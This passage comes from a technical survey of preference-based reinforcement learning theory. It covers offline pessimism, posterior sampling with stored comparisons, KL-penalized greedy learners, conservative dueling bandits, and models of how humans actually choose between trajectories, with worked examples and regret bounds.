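The remedy is pessimism, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. The FREEHAND algorithm of Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keeps all reward functions whose log-likelihood is close to the best fit's. It then returns the policy that maximizes

min over the remaining reward functions of [ score of π − average score of a reference distribution ].

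Comparisons determine the scores only up to an additive constant, and subtracting the reference cancels that constant. For the reference, Zhan and colleagues recommend the distribution that produced one side of the stored pairs.

For linear scores and a confidence ellipsoid of radius γ around ŵ, the worst case has a simple formula:

⟨φ(π) − φ_ref, ŵ⟩ − γ ‖φ(π) − φ_ref‖_{V⁻¹},

where φ_ref is the average feature vector of the reference. LPbRL adds a margin of this form to a policy's estimated lead, while the offline learner subtracts it. An online learner that overrates a policy will run it and discover the mistake, but an offline learner never gets that chance. In the example, suppose C won its one comparison and has a fitted lead of 1.5 over A. Its uncertainty is about 1, so with γ = 2 and A as the reference its worst-case lead is −0.5, and the learner stays with A.

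### Why the data must cover a good policy

A short argument bounds the loss. Let π be any policy we would like to match. If the true weights are in the ellipsoid, the worst-case lead of π over the reference is at most 2γ‖φ(π) − φ_ref‖_{V⁻¹} below its true lead. The chosen policy π̂ has at least as good a worst case as π, and its true lead is at least its worst case. Therefore

s(π) − s(π̂) ≤ 2γ ‖φ(π) − φ_ref‖_{V⁻¹}.

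The only uncertainty on the right-hand side is the uncertainty about π, so the data have to cover a good policy but not the bad ones. If a fixed share of the stored comparisons tests the direction φ(π) − φ_ref, the norm shrinks like 1/√N. If C had been the best route in the example, a single comparison would have left the norm at about 1, and the pessimistic learner would not have chosen C.

The coverage requirement can be hard to meet when episodes are long. Suppose the old data came from a policy that chose among 4 actions at random, and the dynamics are deterministic. Each correct action appears in a quarter of the visits to its state, but a complete five-step trajectory of the best policy appears only once in 1,024 episodes on average. With 20 steps, it appears about once in 10¹² episodes. Zhan and colleagues' measure of coverage is never worse than this ratio between trajectory probabilities.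 It can be much better when the score depends on a few features, because other trajectories then give information about the same weights. They also prove lower bounds showing that this problem is harder than offline learning with observed step rewards, where covering individual states and actions is enough.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* gives conditions under which state-action coverage of the best policy is also enough for learning from comparisons. Its bound includes constants that measure how well preferences identify scores in the relevant range. But learning may be statistically intractable for objectives that are nonlinear functions of the whole trajectory.

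Pessimism also makes planning harder. Zhan and colleagues say their max-min problem is computationally hard in general, and they suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty term. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses adversarial training to make the policy conservative.

### Turning old comparisons into a prior

A learner that can ask new questions can turn the old comparisons into a probability distribution over weights and use the new questions to narrow it, so it doesn't have to be pessimistic about everything the old data missed. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach for bandits with linear rewards, in an algorithm called warmPref-PS. The learner updates its prior on the stored comparisons before the first online round, then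 explores by sampling weights from the posterior.

PSPL (Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning), which Agnihotri and colleagues presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, extends the idea to environments with states and unknown dynamics. It starts with a normal prior over the weights and a Dirichlet prior, the standard choice for unknown probabilities, over the transitions from each state-action pair. The old comparisons update the first prior, and the transitions recorded in the old trajectories update the second. Each online round then has four steps:

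1. Draw two sets of weights and dynamics from the posterior.
2. Compute the best policy for each set.
3. Run both policies once and ask the rater which trajectory is better.
4. Update the posterior.

The two policies tend to become more alike as the posterior narrows, so the learner needs no separate rule for exploration. At the end, it returns the best policy for the most probable weights and dynamics.

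PSPL also models the competence of the person who made the comparisons. The rater has her own weights, w_r, drawn from a normal distribution centred on w* with standard deviation 1/k. She prefers the first trajectory with probability σ(β⟨φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂), w_r⟩). The parameter k measures how well she knows the true reward, and β measures how consistently she applies her own view of it.

For the delivery robot, with true weights (2, −1), a rater with k = 2 might have the weights (1.5, −1.5). She would then be indifferent to a trip with a hundred extra metres and one extra bump, although its true score is 1 higher. More answers from her would reveal w_r more exactly, but even unlimited answers would leave each weight in w* uncertain by up to 1/k. To reduce this uncertainty, the learner would have to ask other raters whose errors are independent of hers, and the method allows for several raters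 with different k and β.

### The bound on PSPL's simple regret

Agnihotri and colleagues assume that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. They state that after T rounds, with probability at least 1 − 3δ₁,

simple regret ≤ √( 20 δ₂ |S|²|A|H³ log(2T|S||A|/δ₁) / (2T(1 + L) − L) ), with L = log(|S||A|H/δ₁).

The old data enter only through δ₂, a bound on the probability that the best policy estimated from them is wrong:

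δ₂ = 2 exp(−N(1 + r)²) + exp(−N(1 − r)³/4).

Here r bounds the chance that the rater prefers the worse trajectory of a stored pair. The table gives the bound for 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps, 1,000 online rounds, δ₁ = 0.05 and r = 0.2. The highest possible simple regret is 5.

| Stored comparisons N | δ₂ | Bound on simple regret |
|---|---|---|
| none (δ₂ = 1) | 1 | 27.7 |
| 20 | 0.077 | 7.7 |
| 50 | 0.0017 | 1.1 |
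| 100 | 0.000003 | 0.05 |

The bound would take about 39,000 rounds to fall below 5 without old data, but with 100 stored comparisons it appears to guarantee a nearly perfect policy after 1,000 rounds.

This result is too strong to be true, and its proof has three gaps. First, δ₂ does not depend on which trajectories the old data contain. The proof counts wins and losses for each state as if the trajectories in every comparison visited every state, so a hundred comparisons of trajectories that never enter a corridor would count as evidence about the corridor.

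Second, the proof bounds errors in the dynamics but drops the errors in the reward. A bandit with one state and one step has no dynamics to learn, so that part of the argument would give zero error before the first question. Because the proof drops the reward errors, the bound contains neither d nor κ. The bound also tends to zero as T grows for any k, even though the same rater answers the online questions and her answers can't determine w* exactly.

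Third, r has a sign error. The published formula is

r = exp( −βB√(2 log(2√d N))/k − βΔ ) + 1/N,

where Δ is the smallest true score gap among the stored pairs. The derivation gives a plus sign before the first term. With the published sign, a rater who knows less about the reward appears to make fewer mistakes. The next table uses β = 10, B = 1, d = 2, N = 1,000 and Δ = 0.1.

| Rater's knowledge k | r as published | r with the sign corrected |
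|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008 | above 1 (no guarantee) |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

At k = 50, using old data makes the regret bound about 10³¹ times smaller with the published r, but only halves it with the corrected r.

A companion result for bandits does account for coverage. Its analysis drops the options that appeared in the old data and lost every comparison, and keeps the rest. The bound on the probability of dropping the best option contains the term (1 − μ)^(2N), where N is the number of stored comparisons and μ is the probability of sampling the least likely option in the old data. If μ is 0.01, this term is 0.13 for 100 comparisons and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for 1,000.

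### Experiments with PSPL

The experiments give better evidence that old comparisons help. The practical version of PSPL approximates the posterior by randomizing the fit. To draw each sample, it keeps each online comparison with probability 0.75 and each old one with probability 0.6, adds noise to the prior, and finds the best-fitting weights and dynamics.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested this version on two small simulated tasks, RiverSwim and MountainCar, with five runs per setting. In the main experiment, PSPL started with 1,000 stored comparisons from a rater with k = 50 and β = 10, and its regret was lower than that of LPbRL and Dueling Posterior Sampling. Dueling Posterior Sampling also started with the stored comparisons, but LPbRL received none because it has no rule for using them, so PSPL's advantage over LPbRL partly reflects the value of the data. In separate tests, PSPL's regret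 fell substantially when N, k or β increased.

Another experiment applied PSPL to Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 human choices between generated images. Each trajectory was the sequence of steps that generates an image. PSPL reached a higher final reward than Dueling Posterior Sampling. LPbRL was left out because it would have required too much computation.

DPO and IPO, which train a policy directly on stored preferences alone, did worse than PSPL on the simulated tasks. The thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* reports a similar comparison for warmPref-PS and concludes that online learning is needed when the best policy is far from the reference policy.

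### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

Developers of language models rarely compute confidence sets. They usually start from a reference policy π_ref, such as a model trained to imitate good answers, and penalize the learner for moving away from it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this penalty can provide some of the pessimism needed when optimizing a fitted reward.

In the simplest version there is one prompt, and each answer a has a score s(a) between 0 and 1. The learner maximizes

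J(π) = average score under π − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = Σₐ π(a) log( π(a)/π_ref(a) ).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two policies are equal and grows as π puts more probability on answers that the reference rarely gives. A small η means a strong penalty. With many prompts, the objective is J averaged over them.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

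π*_η(a) ∝ π_ref(a) e^(η s(a)).

Without the penalty, a slight change in the scores can switch the best choice from one answer to another, but the penalty makes the probabilities change smoothly. If the reference gives two answers equally often and the first scores g higher, π*_η chooses the first with probability σ(ηg).

This smoothness also makes small errors cheap. Substituting the formula for π*_η into J gives an exact expression for the loss of any policy π:

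J(π*_η) − J(π) = KL(π‖π*_η)/η.

The KL divergence between two nearby distributions is roughly quadratic in their difference. With two answers, if the learner misjudges the gap by a small amount ε, it loses about (η/2) p(1 − p) ε², where p is the probability that π*_η gives the first answer. The table compares this loss for η = 2 with the loss of an unpenalized learner. In each row the true gap is ε. The penalized learner estimates a gap of zero, and the unpenalized learner estimates a gap just below zero, so it picks the wrong answer.

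| Error ε | Loss without a penalty | Loss with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.039 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0006 |

After t comparisons, the error is typically of order 1/√t. An unpenalized learner can lose an amount of this order in each round, and the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is about 2√T. The penalized learner loses an amount of order 1/t, and the sum of 1/t is about log T. For a million rounds, these sums are about 2,000 and 14.

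### Why a greedy learner can explore enough

The errors shrink at this rate only if the learner keeps collecting informative comparisons. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the penalty ensures this. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, every normalized policy of the form π_ref(a)e^(ηs(a)) gives each answer between e^(−η) and e^η times as often as the reference does. At η = 1, the learner gives every answer at least about 37% as often as the reference does, so unlucky early results never make it stop testing an answer.

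Their algorithm fits the scores by maximum likelihood and uses the policy that would be best if the fit were exact. In each round it draws one answer from this policy and one from the reference, asks which is better, and fits again. It has no exploration bonus and needs no confidence set. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the regret is of order

e^η · D · log(N_R T/δ),

where N_R is the number of candidate reward functions and D is a version of the eluder dimension. The factor e^η is the price of relying on the reference policy for exploration. It grows exponentially as the penalty weakens, and the full proof gives the larger factor ηe^(2η). Wu and colleagues obtain the same log T growth when preferences don't come from scores at all, by treating learning as a game between two policies.

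In September 2026, Wang, Hong and Wang, in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026), removed the eluder dimension from the bound for the same algorithm. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its regret is

R_T = O( η e^(2η) log T · log(N_R T/δ) ).

The proof is easiest to follow for numerical rewards:

1. The regret of round t is at most η times the average squared error of the fit, measured on answers from a policy between the fitted one and the best one.
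2. Any two policies of this form differ by a factor of at most e^(2η) in how often they give an answer. The average squared error under the new policy is therefore at most e^(2η) times the error under any earlier one.
3. The squared errors under the t − 1 earlier policies add up to a logarithmic amount, so their average is of order 1/t.
4. Adding 1/t over the rounds gives log T.

Bounds for learning from comparisons normally depend on κ as well, but score gaps here are at most 1, so κ is at most 5.1 and counts as a constant in these bounds.

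The new result matters most for rich classes of reward functions, whose eluder dimension can be very large. Wang and colleagues also analyze an algorithm that explores deliberately, with regret of order min( ηD, √(DT) ) up to logarithmic factors. The greedy bound is better only if e^(2η) log T is below about D. With T = 10,000 and D = 40, η must be below about 0.7.

Simulations show the same trade-off. Wang and colleagues tested learning from numerical rewards with three prompts and three answers, using values of η from 0.5 to 2,000 and runs of 5,000 rounds. The greedy learner had much lower regret when η was small or moderate, but the exploring learner did better when η was large enough to make the penalty very weak. Wu and colleagues tested learning from comparisons with six answers and η = 1. The two learners improved at nearly the same rate, but the greedy learner had slightly higher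 regret.

The penalty can also make greedy learning safe offline. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of stored comparisons needed to come within ε of the penalized optimum is of order 1/ε, instead of the usual 1/ε². Their bound is proportional to a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of how often the reference policy produces a pair of answers to how often that pair appears in the stored data. This coefficient is large if the reference policy often takes route C but the data almost never include it, so the result is consistent with the earlier example in which the greedy learner chose route C. The bound also contains ηe^(2η), so raising η from 1 to 5 multiplies it by about 15,000.

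### What log T regret leaves out

All of this regret is measured against π*_η, the best policy after subtracting the penalty. That policy can be far from the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer scores 1, another scores 0, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. The table shows the results when the learner plays π*_η from the start and so has no penalized regret.

| η | Chance of the better answer | Score lost in 10,000 rounds | Factor ηe^(2η) in the greedy bound |
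|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 2,700 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1,200 | 110 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 67 | 110,000 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.5 | 4.9 billion |

For any fixed η, the lost score in the third column grows linearly with the number of rounds, so the learner has linear regret under the measure used in the earlier sections.

In general, the average score of π*_η is at most log(1/π_ref(a*))/η below the best, where a* is the best answer. To keep the total loss from this gap near √T, η has to grow like √T. The greedy bound is then useless, and the bound for deliberate exploration returns to order √(DT). The log T results therefore don't contradict the √T lower bound, because they concern an easier target.

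Whether that target is right depends on the reference. If the reference captures something the fitted score leaves out, such as fluent language, staying close to it is part of the goal. But if the reference rarely gives good answers, the penalty can preserve that fault. Suppose the best answer scores 1, all others score 0, and the reference gives the best answer one time in a thousand. The penalized optimum then gives the best answer only 0.27% of the time at η = 1, and only 13% at η = 5.

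These guarantees also cover only one prompt and one answer at a time, not tasks where an action changes the next state.

### A baseline that the learner must not undercut

A company that replaces a working recommendation system may care about losses during learning as well as the final result. Maximum-Informative-Pair, the dueling-bandit algorithm behind LPbRL, can show a user two poor options because the difference between them is uncertain. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, October 2026) adds a limit on how far the learner's performance may fall below an existing baseline.

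They measure an option x by q(x), its probability of beating the best available option. Under the Bradley-Terry model, q(x) is ½ for the best option and σ(−g) for one that scores g lower. Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the options in round i, and bᵢ the baseline's choice. For every t, the learner must satisfy

Σᵢ max( q(xᵢ), q(yᵢ) ) ≥ (1 − α) Σᵢ q(bᵢ), summed over the first t rounds.

With α = 0.05, the better of the two options must be at least 95% as good as the baseline on average. The constraint depends only on score differences, so comparisons can provide evidence about it.

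Safety tests designed for numerical rewards don't transfer directly to comparisons. They maintain a lower bound on the total reward so far, but comparisons can't determine the constant common to all scores. Deb and colleagues give an example in which one such test leads to linear regret even if the learner knows the baseline's scores exactly. A cautious learner with numerical rewards can also play the baseline, but in a duel, comparing the baseline with itself gives no information.

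Their algorithm for linear scores, MaxInP-BC, keeps a safety budget that starts at zero. In each round it does the following:

1. It finds the most uncertain pair of promising options, as Maximum-Informative-Pair does.
2. It computes c, an upper bound on the average shortfall of that pair. The slope of the logistic curve is at most ¼, so the better option has q of at least ½ − c/4.
3. It adds ½ − c/4 − (1 − α)q(b) to the budget and shows the pair, provided the budget stays at or above zero.
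4. Otherwise it shows the baseline with the promising option whose difference from the baseline is most uncertain, and adds αq(b) to the budget.

Suppose the baseline scores 1 below the best option, so q(b) = 0.27, and α = 0.05. A pair with c = 2 has a guaranteed q of zero and uses 0.256 of the budget. Each fallback round adds 0.013, so the learner has to use the baseline 19 times before it can show one such pair. As it learns, c falls, and once c is below about 0.98 the pair no longer uses any budget. The fallback rounds help c fall faster, because each tests a difference at least half as uncertain as the one the learner wanted to test.

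With high probability, the constraint holds in every round and the regret is of order

κd√T + Δκ²d²/(α²q²), up to logarithms,

where Δ is the largest gap between the baseline and the best option, and q = σ(−Δ). The first term is the same as without the constraint. The second is the cost of safety, which does not grow with T but can be large. With d = 2, κ = 9.5, α = 0.05 and Δ = 1, and leaving out constants, it is about 2 million. The first term overtakes it only after about 11 billion rounds.

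Deb and colleagues measured a much lower penalty in 50 simulated problems of 10,000 rounds each, with 10 features, 50 options per round and α = 0.05. The safety ratio in the table is the left side of the constraint divided by the baseline's total, and it should never fall below 0.95.

| Method | Lowest average safety ratio | Regret relative to Maximum-Informative-Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-Informative-Pair | 0.839 | 1 |
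| MaxInP-BC | 0.991 | 1.39 |
| Always choosing the baseline | 1 | about 4.9 |

Maximum-Informative-Pair stayed below 0.95 for roughly the first 100 rounds. The algorithms were tuned, and MaxInP-BC used a margin of error 0.05 times the size the theory requires, so the safety proof does not cover the version tested. A second algorithm, which allows nonlinear scores, also met its constraint, but its regret was 2.69 times that of its unconstrained counterpart.

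The guarantee has two limits. The constraint applies to the running total, so a learner that has built up a budget may still show two poor options in one round. It also counts only the better option in each pair, as weak regret does, so pairing the baseline with a reckless policy would count as safe even if a robot had to run both. Deb and colleagues leave the extension to trajectories open, because the learner's policy would then determine which states it reaches.

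### The constraints compared

| Prior information | What it assumes | What it changes in the bound | If the prior data are poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old comparisons, with no new ones | The data cover a good policy | The loss of a pessimistic policy falls like √(d/N) | The loss may not shrink, however large N is |
| Old comparisons as a prior (PSPL) | The learner knows the rater's competence | Simple regret is multiplied by √δ₂, but the proof has gaps | New answers must correct the prior, and can't correct errors that the same rater repeats |
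| Reference policy with a KL penalty | The reference gives good answers often enough | Growth like log T instead of √T, with a factor of ηe^(2η), against the penalized optimum | The penalized optimum is itself poor |
| Baseline that the learner must not undercut | The learner knows the baseline's quality, or limits on it | An added term of order Δκ²d²/(α²q²) that does not grow with T | The constraint protects users less, and the added term is larger |

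## What happens when people do not choose as the model says?

The earlier guarantees assume that a person compares total scores and that a known curve turns the difference into the probability of choosing one option over the other. Real people may judge something other than the score, follow a different curve, have preferences that no score can represent, or give biased answers. Collecting more answers averages out random errors but not the errors these departures cause.

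### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips score −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each one half the time, but most people would probably prefer the first.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good each decision was. An action's decision loss is the amount by which it lowers the best average score the robot can still achieve. The losses add up to 0 in the first clip and 4 in the second, and the person tends to prefer the clip with the smaller total. (Knox and colleagues call this total the clip's regret, which is different from the learner's regret R_T.)

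They tested the idea with a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep cost 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a point or two. The participants learned these rewards before comparing clips, so the researchers could calculate the score and decision loss of every clip. After attention and comprehension checks, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. For each model, they fitted only a scale factor and measured log-loss on held-out answers.

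| Model | Average log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Total score | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Decision loss | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Decision loss predicted the answers better, though neither model predicted them well. Other evidence also suggests that people consider more than a clip's total reward. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a study in which five volunteers were shown each clip's total reward as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most volunteers still chose the clip with the lower total because the other one looked clumsy.

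The quality of a decision also depends on what the robot will do next. Driving along a cliff edge may be a good choice for a perfect driver but not for a clumsy one. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving safely and others a video of it crashing. Both groups then chose between faster and more cautious driving. With 46 people per group, those who saw the crash gave more cautious answers than those who saw safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a related model, in which the person only needs to understand what happens under the policy being judged.

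### What the standard fit then learns

Total score and decision loss lead to the same preferences between complete episodes that start in the same state and involve no chance. The preferences differ for short clips and when chance affects the outcome.

In the delivery robot example, entering the corridor adds a hundred metres to a trip, and also four bumps if the robot gets stuck. If it gets stuck 60% of the time, entering lowers its average score by 0.4 under the true weights (2, −1), so it should stay out. A person who judges outcomes prefers a trip through the corridor to staying out 88% of the time if the robot didn't get stuck, and 12% of the time if it did. A person who judges decisions prefers either trip to staying out 40% of the time, because the robot made the same decision in both.

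The lucky and unlucky trips differ from staying out by (1, 0) and (1, 4). The weights (−0.4, 0) reproduce the second person's answers exactly, although they make distance slightly bad and bumps harmless. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, explain that the standard fit estimates each step's optimal advantage, which is the negative of its decision loss, instead of its reward.

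The fitted weights still lead to the right decision about this corridor. In general, the average decision loss along a policy's trajectories equals the policy's shortfall in average score, so a fit that can represent the decision loss of every step ranks all policies correctly in the original environment.

Two features are usually too few for this. Suppose a second corridor also adds a hundred metres but is always clear, and the learner asks about both corridors equally often. The person prefers entering the second one 88% of the time, and the best-fitting weights become (1.07, −0.37). With these weights, entering the first corridor appears to add 0.19 on average, so the robot enters it, and its regret grows by 0.4 per round however many answers it collects.

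Errors in the fit can matter even when there are enough features. If the fitted values add up to a positive total around some loop, a planner may send the robot round it repeatedly. Knox and colleagues recommend choosing the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state, which avoids this problem and requires no planning.

### A different link function

Suppose instead that the person does judge total score but answers at random one time in ten. At a score difference of z, she prefers the first trip with probability

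F(z) = 0.05 + 0.9σ(z).

With unlimited data, the logistic fit converges to the weights w for which the average of

( F(⟨x, w*⟩) − σ(⟨x, w⟩) ) x

over the questions is zero. The solution depends on which feature differences x the learner asks about. Suppose half its questions are about one extra bump and the other half are about extra distance. The fitted bump weight is then −0.89, but the distance weight depends on how much longer the longer trip is.

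| Extra distance in each distance question | Fitted distance weight | Bumps that appear to cancel out 100 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 1.68 | 1.9 |
| 200 metres | 1.32 | 1.5 |
| 300 metres | 0.97 | 1.1 |

The true value in the last column is 2. In the last row, the robot would turn down a trip with 200 extra metres and three extra bumps, even though that trip is actually better by 1.

In some cases the wrong curve changes only the scale of the weights. If the questions cover all directions symmetrically, the symmetry keeps the fit from leaning to either side of w*, so it points in the right direction. The same is approximately true if all the score differences are small, because both curves are then nearly straight. An online learner chooses its questions for other reasons, so neither condition is guaranteed.

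A more flexible feature map doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Even with one feature per trajectory, the fit can rank every trajectory correctly and still misjudge a policy's average score. Suppose a policy scores 1 more than a fixed alternative in nine runs out of ten and 12 less in the tenth, so its average is 0.3 lower. Because the person sometimes answers at random, even the worst trajectory wins 5% of the time. If the learner compares each trajectory with the alternative, it estimates the differences as 0.89 and −2.94, so the policy appears better by 0.5 on average.

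### Learning without a known link

The learner can estimate the curve together with the scores. Statisticians call this a single-index model because the answer depends on the features only through one number. Comparisons among three trajectories, A, B and C, limit how the scores can be stretched and the curve adjusted while still explaining the same answers. The gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If these gaps cover a wide enough range, the only transformation that preserves all such sums is multiplication by a constant.

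For example, suppose the reward gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 2. The person who sometimes answers at random then prefers A to B 84% of the time, and B to C equally often. From these rates, the logistic model predicts that she will prefer A to C 97% of the time, but the true figure is 93%. The difference is evidence about the shape of the curve that relates reward gaps to choice probabilities.

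Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, applies this idea to language models. The aim is the policy with the highest average score within a fixed distance of a reference policy. Multiplying all scores by a positive constant doesn't change that policy, so the learner doesn't need to know their scale. One of his methods fits the best increasing curve for each candidate policy and chooses the policy under which the answers are most probable. He proves that this method converges to the right policy even when the link is unknown, provided the comparisons are varied enough and the candidates include that policy. The proof gives no rate of convergence, but the paper gives rates for two other methods.

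*Single Index Bandits* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies online learning in bandits where the learner observes a reward for one option at a time. Its ESTOR algorithm has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for any increasing link that meets standard conditions. This regret grows with T at the same rate as the d√T bounds that *Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits* (2026) lists for algorithms that know the link. The ESTOR result does not cover comparisons between trajectories.

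### Circular and mixed preferences

Sometimes no single score can account for the answers. Suppose three people rank three routes, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A score that matched these majorities would have to satisfy s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A), which is impossible.

If the learner compares all pairs equally often, the best fit gives the three routes equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair. If it compares only A with B and B with C, the fit predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, but C actually beats A 67% of the time.

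Mixed preferences cause problems even when they don't form a cycle. Suppose 60% of people have the weights (2, −1), and the other 40%, who care more about bumps, have the weights (2, −5). The table shows how often a randomly chosen person prefers a longer, bumpier trip.

| Feature difference | Share who prefer the longer trip | Average score difference |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.46 | −0.6 |
| (4, 4) | 0.59 | −2.4 |

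No weight vector can fit both rows, because multiplying a feature difference by four cannot change the sign of its score. A learner trained only on answers to the second question will rank the longer trip higher, although that trip has the lower average score. When differences are large, the answers measure how many people prefer each trip but not how strongly.

One person can also have conflicting aims. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people answer that two trajectories are incomparable, for instance if one is faster and the other safer. Their model gives each trajectory a score for each objective. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model with the behaviour they require has a log-likelihood that is concave in the score differences for every answer. Gradient ascent on the log-likelihood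 may therefore stop at a local maximum that is not the global maximum.

The generalized bilinear preference model can represent cycles. It gives each pair of options the probability

P(a ≻ b) = σ( φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b) ),

where Θ is an unknown d × d matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ, so that swapping the options swaps their win probabilities. For example, place the features of A, B and C at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, and let Θ have 0.8 and −0.8 off the diagonal and zeros on it. Each route then beats the next one two times out of three. The ordinary linear model is a special case, if we add a feature that always equals 1.

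With circular preferences there may be no best option, so the usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half the time against any opponent. In the example, that policy chooses each route a third of the time. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, add a penalty of strength 1/η that keeps the policy smooth. They measure how far the first of the learner's two policies falls short of a draw against its strongest opponent, with the penalty included. For a greedy learner, the sum of these shortfalls is of order

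min( ηd⁴(log T)²/C, d²√(T/C) ), up to logarithms,

where C measures how well the features of the available options cover every direction. The first bound works because the penalty makes the shortfall proportional to the squared error in Θ. We saw the same effect with the KL penalty, but here it holds for any strongly convex penalty.

This flexibility adds unknowns. With 40 features, Θ has 780 unknown entries, while the standard model has 40 weights. Even with C = 1 and ignoring constant factors, the √T bound falls below T only after about 2.6 million rounds. Lee, Hong and colleagues also analyze a learner that explores first and then commits to one policy, with regret of order √(ηrT)/C², where 2r is the rank of Θ. This can be better if r is small. Both results cover prompts and answers, not tasks with changing states.

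### Unreliable sources

Developers often collect answers from several annotators or from other AI models. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, published in March 2026 by Shi, Liang and colleagues, assumes that a true score exists but that each source may deviate from it. In every round, M sources compare the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. If pₜ* is the correct preference probability in round t and pₜᵐ is the probability for source m, then

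Σₜ |pₜᵐ − pₜ*| ≤ ω for every source m.

The deviation budget ω limits each source's total bias over T rounds, but the bias can depend on earlier rounds. The paper measures regret in win probability against the reference policy. As explained above, this measure can hide an exponential factor in the score.

No algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of max( √(T/M), ω ). The first term comes from random errors and shrinks with more sources. The second term appears even with only two options, where one beats the reference with probability ½ + ω/T and the other with probability ½. If all sources answer at random, each stays within its budget of ω, but the learner can't tell which option is better. When the better option is itself chosen at random, the learner picks the wrong one half the time on average, so its expected regret is ω/2.

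With known dynamics and linear scores, the paper's algorithm has regret of order d√(T/M) + dω, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound except for the factor d. The algorithm gives less weight to answers about poorly tested directions, where a biased answer could change the fit most. A learner that pools all answers and ignores bias can have regret of order min(ω√T, T). The table compares the two rates for 10,000 rounds and four sources, omitting constants and logarithms.

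| Budget ω | Average bias per answer | Regret no algorithm can avoid | Possible regret with simple pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 500 | 10,000 |

Bias starts to dominate when ω is about √(T/M), or 50 in this example. Beyond that point, adding sources cannot improve the worst case. If the average bias stays at 0.05, ω and the unavoidable regret both grow in proportion to T, so more rounds don't lower the unavoidable regret per round.

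This is a worst-case result, and a persistent bias can be harmless. When the score difference is 2, the person who answers one question in ten at random has a probability of choosing the better trip that is 0.038 below the model's, but she still chooses it more often than not.

If the dynamics are unknown, the bound has an additional term of order √T that doesn't shrink with M, because more annotators don't provide more trajectories. The learner also needs an upper limit on ω in advance. Shi and colleagues suggest √(T/M), which preserves the usual √(T/M) rate as long as the true bias is no larger than this limit. If the bias is larger, the guarantee no longer holds.

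### Why researchers still use the standard model

The standard model is easy to fit because its log-likelihood is concave. Fitting a model based on decision loss is harder because it requires the best achievable score from every state, which changes whenever the weights change. Knox and colleagues had to approximate this score using a set of policies computed in advance.

The standard model can also produce good policies even when it predicts individual choices poorly. In the delivery game, Knox and colleagues trained both models on subsets of the human answers. With about 180 or more answers, both always led to nearly optimal policies, though decision loss usually did slightly better. With 18 to 90 answers, decision loss succeeded more often. The researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the standard model. Without that data, the standard model did worse than a random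 policy.

The model's predictions are most reliable when the different theories of choice agree, as they do for complete trajectories with no randomness. The distinction between scores and decisions also largely disappears for single answers from a language model, which Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) treat as one-step decisions in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. The earlier language-model experiment, in which a linear fit predicted about 70% of held-out choices, used single answers.

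A designer can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in the delivery game and found that asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards total score, with nine people in each group. Teaching people to calculate total score had a stronger effect, which carried over to a different game. Teaching them to calculate decision loss worked in the original game but not in the new one, perhaps because the calculation was tiring.

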